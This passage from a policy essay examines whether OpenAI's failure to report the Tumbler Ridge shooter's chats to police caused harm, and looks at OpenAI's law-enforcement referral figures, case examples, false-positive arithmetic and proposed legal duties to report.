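To win damages for negligence, the plaintiffs generally have to show that OpenAI's silence was wrong and that it affected the outcome. British Columbia claims that a report to the RCMP would have averted the shooting, but there are two good reasons to doubt this.

First, the police already knew Van Rootselaar. CTV News reported that officers had been to her home several times over the previous few years and had apprehended her under the province's Mental Health Act, which allows them to take someone they consider dangerous to hospital for assessment. They had also seized guns from the home about two years before the attack, but the lawful owner successfully petitioned to get them back. A report from OpenAI would have added to what the police knew, but it would not have been their first warning.

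The second is that the planning may have begun after the ban, on a different service. In October 2026, US authorities charged James Cody Bryant, of Bellingham in Washington state, with conspiracy to murder persons in a foreign country. According to the criminal complaint, Bryant and Van Rootselaar discussed preparations for the attack in private Discord messages from November 2025 until the day it happened. The complaint alleges that in January Van Rootselaar asked whether Bryant would report her if she attacked her old school instead of a mall, and that Bryant promised not to tell anyone. If she was still choosing between targets in January, the police might have found no plan the previous June.

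These are also allegations, and Bryant has pleaded not guilty. She is in custody awaiting a trial next year. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. prosecution opposes release of alleged co-conspirator in B.C. mass shooting* (2026), her lawyers argue that the government has misconstrued the nearly 74,000 texts between her and Van Rootselaar. Messages with one friend also can't show that Van Rootselaar had made no plans earlier or elsewhere. British Columbia alleges that Van Rootselaar used her second ChatGPT account to plan the attack. If so, OpenAI missed a later and perhaps clearer warning because it had not connected the account to her.

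The plaintiffs' best answer is that the police did not need to uncover a plot in June 2025 if they could keep weapons away from her. She had no licence to own any. The Canadian Press' *FBI depicts Tumbler Ridge shooter's guns, including 'SKS' once confiscated by RCMP* (2026) reports that, according to the FBI's complaint, Bryant told officers that she stole guns and ammunition from her family's safe and hid them in her room. Canadian police can seize guns without a warrant in a mental health case if they fear for public safety, and they had already taken guns from this home.

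A report would also have let the police consider the chats alongside what they already knew about their visits, the hospital assessments and the guns in the house. OpenAI's reviewers presumably knew none of this. Several days of gun violence scenarios might not look like a credible threat from an anonymous user, but could look much more serious from a teenager with this history. This is a strong argument for a lower threshold, because the company has to judge credibility without the facts that would help most.

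The effect of a report would have depended partly on when the family got the seized guns back. The RCMP did not give a date, but a relative told The Globe and Mail that it was roughly a month before the attack. If that is right, OpenAI could have reported the chats more than six months before the guns were returned, early enough for the police to use them to oppose the return.

It also depends on which guns she used, and the evidence conflicts. In February the RCMP's commander in British Columbia said police had never before seized the two firearms they believed she had used, Global News reported. The FBI's complaint describes an SKS rifle that the RCMP had once confiscated. Global News' *Court filing claims RCMP allegedly returned gun later used in Tumbler Ridge* (2026) covers a November filing that contradicts the RCMP more directly. Even if the RCMP's statement is correct, police might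 have removed other weapons from the house if they had searched it again in the summer of 2025.

A referral would probably have given the police a real chance to prevent the attack, but the province's claim that it would have prevented the attack goes further than the evidence. OpenAI's lawyers can point out that the guns were returned to a home that officers had visited repeatedly and where they had already apprehended Van Rootselaar. One more report, about violent scenarios typed into a chatbot, might not have changed the outcome.

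## Referrals in practice and the case for a legal duty to report

On 30 October 2026, fourteen months after disclosing that it might report users to the police, OpenAI wrote in a post called *Community safety report and new protections for teens* that it had made "over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026". It said these were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots".

### A count without a breakdown

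Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI did not name the countries or agencies that received the referrals. The company also did not say how many referrals concerned threats to a specific person, how many led to arrests or charges, how many turned out to be mistaken, or how the total compared with any earlier quarter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that outsiders cannot check the total.

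The number does at least show that referrals are rare. There was roughly one over three months for every four million of the 800 million weekly users OpenAI reported in November 2025. The lack of figures for earlier quarters is a bigger problem. OpenAI loosened its criteria some months before February 2026, and figures from before the change would show how many more people it reports as a result.

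OpenAI also promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. The company says it will explain how it trains its systems to detect and respond to violence, give anonymised examples and include "relevant data". According to Rijo, it did not list the metrics it will publish. Unless OpenAI adds older figures, the first report will start too late for a comparison with the old threshold.

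The post also describes measures short of a referral. ChatGPT will be able to end the chat when a user seems fixated on seriously hurting someone, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. These measures give the company options besides banning a worrying user or calling the police. They may not stop a determined user, since the Tumbler Ridge shooter opened a second account after her ban.

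### The farmer in Espírito Santo

OpenAI supported its claim about disrupted plots by linking to two news reports. One was about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. Police say his conversations with ChatGPT over about two months pointed to a possible plan to kill his eight-year-old son, attack other people and then kill himself (Diniz, 2026, *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*, BBC News Brasil).

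OpenAI sent his messages to the FBI, which alerted the Brazilian authorities. A cybercrime unit in the Ministry of Justice passed the case to the state police, who arrested him three days later, on 19 June. Breno Andrade, who heads the state's cybercrime police station, told the BBC that his officers had prioritised the case because the father allegedly meant to kill the boy by 20 June, the day after the arrest.

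The farmer denies that he intended to harm his son. His lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot, and that everyone would end up in prison if that were a crime. Police found four bottles of unidentified substances and a rope tied in a noose. InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), a Ukrainian version of the BBC's story, quotes Andrade as saying that the search had confirmed everything the platform reported. That seems premature, because investigators were still waiting for forensic results and trying to find out whether he had really approached a hired killer, as he had told ChatGPT. Under Brazilian law, a person generally commits a crime only by starting to carry it out.

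The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August because the investigation was running late, according to Oslobođenje's *Rekao je ChatGPT-ju da želi da ubije sina, a onda je uhapšen* (2026). He had to wear an electronic tag and stay away from his son and the boy's mother. As of mid-September prosecutors had not charged him. The public evidence does not show whether the referral saved a child's life or only led to the detention of a man with violent fantasies.

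### The former analyst in Florida

Rijo describes the other linked report only as a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. The case is probably the prosecution of Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst, in Palm Beach County. Zhou began telling ChatGPT about a break-up in March 2026 and later threatened rape and murder. "I will kill her by the end of this month," he wrote of his former girlfriend, according to Asiae's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. Waldvogel and De Vynck's *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* reports that a police affidavit describes a plan to wait by her car and shoot her when she came back from volleyball practice.

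In May the FBI told the local police that OpenAI had contacted it. Officers used the messages to identify the woman and went to check that she was safe. They learned that Zhou had been harassing her since she left him, and she had kept screenshots. This is much stronger evidence than police in Brazil have made public, because it shows Zhou acting against the woman outside the chat. He pleaded guilty on 13 August to three felonies, including aggravated stalking and written threats to kill, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report that cites USA Today. Under the plea deal he received eight years' probation and avoided prison and a felony conviction.

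It is impossible to know whether Zhou would have killed her, but the referral brought police to a woman who was in some danger. It may also have come late. Zhou's threats began in March, but the local police did not hear of them until May, by which time he was threatening her family too. Published reports do not show whether OpenAI or the FBI was responsible for the delay.

Neither case falls in the quarter OpenAI was describing. Police arrested the farmer in June, and the FBI passed on the report about Zhou in May, so both referrals came before July. OpenAI has therefore given no example from the 200.

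### The missing replies

In both cases, police received the user's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. The police in Espírito Santo confirm this, and the farmer's lawyer objects to it. In Florida, a deputy who read Zhou's messages without the replies still found that they "weren't 'vague emotional outbursts'" but showed rehearsal and planning, according to a Palm Beach Post report quoted by The Daily Wire.

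Maíra Fernandes, a Brazilian criminal lawyer, told the BBC that investigators need the whole exchange because it could show whether the chatbot was only reacting to the farmer or steering the conversation. A message about poison reads differently if ChatGPT had just proposed a crime story. OpenAI declined to tell the BBC why it left out ChatGPT's replies. It may have wanted to disclose as little as possible, but it also has an interest in withholding replies, since several lawsuits accuse ChatGPT of encouraging violence or delusion, and replies that did so would help the plaintiffs. Police can still demand the replies with a warrant, but they may already have arrested someone by then.

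A French case shows how hard it can be to classify a result. On 3 April 2026, a police tactical unit in Strasbourg arrested a 37-year-old man who had asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. Officers found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked an AI questions. He had a psychiatric history and was hospitalised against his will after his release from custody. Particle News' *FBI flag of ChatGPT threat leads to RAID arrest in Strasbourg* credits the FBI with detecting the exchange and does not establish that OpenAI reported it. His case could count as a false positive, since he had no gun and faced no trial, or as a success, since doctors evidently thought he needed treatment.

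### Why false positives can outnumber real threats

Even an accurate system will mostly flag harmless people if the people it is meant to find are rare enough. In the example below, the figure of 800 million weekly users comes from OpenAI, and all the other numbers are invented.

Suppose 80 of those users are planning an attack, and software flags 90% of them but only 1 in 10,000 of the other users. Human reviewers then pass on 80% of the real cases and 1% of the false ones.

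| | Planning an attack | Not planning an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 80 | about 800 million |
| Software flags | 72 | about 80,000 |
| Reviewers refer to police | about 58 | about 800 |

One in 1,100 of the software's flags is correct. The reviewers are much more accurate, but about fourteen of every fifteen people they report were not going to attack anyone. The system also misses 22 of the 80 attackers.

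Multiplying odds gives the same result. Before any flag, the odds that a given user is planning an attack are 1 to 10 million. An attacker is 9,000 times as likely as anyone else to be flagged (90% against 0.01%), and a reviewer is 80 times as likely to refer an attacker (80% against 1%). Multiplying these gives odds of 0.072 to 1, or about 58 to 800.

The result depends heavily on the guesses. If reviewers let through only 0.1% of the false flags, the false referrals fall to 80 and about 42% of all referrals are correct. Ten times as many attackers would also raise that percentage to about 42%. A total such as "over 200" fits almost any of these outcomes, because it could include 150 real plots or 15.

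How much the errors matter depends on what the police do next. Fourteen unnecessary doorstep conversations might be justified if they came with stopping one murder, but fourteen armed raids, or fourteen detentions of 54 days each, would be much harder to defend.

OpenAI could replace several of the guesses with data it presumably has: how many accounts its software flags for violence, how many of those its reviewers dismiss, and how many they refer. To learn how many referrals were right, it would need the police to tell it what they found. Missed cases are the hardest to count. The company could check whether people later charged with attacks had used ChatGPT, and have staff read a random sample of conversations that the software passed as harmless, although this would mean more people reading private chats.

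OpenAI has published figures of this kind for another tool, software released in November 2026 that detects images of child sexual abuse. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that at fal, one of the companies that tested it, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. OpenAI estimated that the tool would flag 48% fewer images than its existing one while finding about as many abusive ones. Such figures are easier to produce for images than for threats, because a reviewer can see whether a picture shows abuse but can't confirm a person's intentions by reading a conversation. But OpenAI could just as easily publish the share of flagged threats that reviewers dismiss.

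### Who should set the threshold

Eby, British Columbia's premier, wants governments to set the threshold for reporting to police instead of AI companies. A legal duty would hold every company to the same rule, and none could quietly change it, as OpenAI changed its own. The duty would also take the decision away from executives with a reputation to protect. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege that the decision went wrong because such executives made it.

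Patricia Peck, a Brazilian specialist in digital law, told the BBC that an ethical duty to act, and in some cases a legal one, arises once a conversation points to a specific victim, available means and an immediate risk. This cautious test is close to the one OpenAI dropped, and it might not have covered the Tumbler Ridge chats.

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, prefers transparency and common standards to a lower threshold for reporting. The false-positive example gives this view some support. If a law punished companies for missing threats but not for reporting harmless people, reviewers would sensibly refer more cases. If they passed on 95% of the real cases and 5% of the false ones, they would report about 11 more attackers and 3,200 more innocent people. A law could reduce this pressure by protecting companies that reasonably decide not to report, but it would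 then do less for victims.

Fernandes has a more basic objection. She warned that if reports based on an AI system's assessment become routine, the police could investigate anyone because of how the system had interpreted their words. A legal duty to report would make this worse in one respect, because the company would be gathering evidence on the state's orders. But companies already do this work without outside supervision, and the person reported may never learn why the police came. A law could at least require companies to keep records and be audited, whether or not it changed the threshold for reporting.

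The reporting of child sexual abuse material shows how a legal duty can increase reporting. US providers that knowingly fail to report it face fines of up to $850,000 for a first offence, and OpenAI makes far more of these reports than referrals to police. These reports can also be mistaken. In 2022 The New York Times described a father in San Francisco who had photographed his small son's groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures and the company reported him. The police cleared him, but Google would not restore his account.

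### Existing laws in North America and Europe

In 2025 California passed SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. New York has a similar law. Neither requires a company to tell the police that a user has threatened someone else. Another California law of 2025, SB 53, requires the largest AI developers to alert an authority within 24 hours to certain incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But it covers failures such as the theft of a model or a loss of control over it, so a user's plan to shoot people would not qualify.

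Prosecutors and courts may push companies towards reporting even without a new statute. In April 2026, Florida opened a criminal investigation into whether ChatGPT played a role in a shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. OpenAI denies that it did. If the Tumbler Ridge families win in court, the threat of damages could have much the same effect as a legal duty to report, with juries deciding after the fact where the threshold for reporting should have been.

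Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act already imposes a duty to report. A hosting provider that learns of information raising a suspicion of a crime "involving a threat to the life or safety" of a person must promptly inform the authorities of the member state concerned. The duty covers suspected crimes that have happened, are under way or are likely to happen. This threshold is lower than OpenAI's, because suspicion is enough and the danger need not be imminent.

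It is less clear that the article covers chatbots. The Act defines hosting as storing user-provided information at the user's request. ChatGPT keeps a history of what people type and upload, which fits the definition fairly well. OpenAI could reply that people come to ChatGPT for answers and that the storage is incidental. The company publishes transparency reports under the Act, which suggests it accepts that the Act covers some of its services, though not necessarily private chats.

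If Article 18 applies, the law requires some European referrals. It would probably have required a report in a case like Tumbler Ridge, where employees had read the messages and some suspected real violence. OpenAI would still have had no duty to look for those messages, because Article 8 of the Act rules out any general obligation to monitor users.

American lawmakers have a constitutional reason for similar restraint. The Fourth Amendment does not normally cover searches that a private company makes on its own initiative, but it can apply if the government is sufficiently involved. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug and alcohol tests that private railways gave their workers under federal rules, including tests that the rules allowed but did not require. If Congress required OpenAI to scan every conversation for threats,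 a defendant could argue that the company had searched his chats on the government's behalf without a warrant, and ask the court to exclude them as evidence. He would also have to convince the court that users can expect privacy in their chats.

Congress avoided this problem with child abuse material. Providers must report the material they know about, but the statute does not require them to monitor users or search for it, and appeals courts have generally treated their scanning as a private search for that reason. A duty to report threats could follow the same model and apply only once an employee has read the messages. But a company could then reduce its obligations by having its staff read fewer messages.
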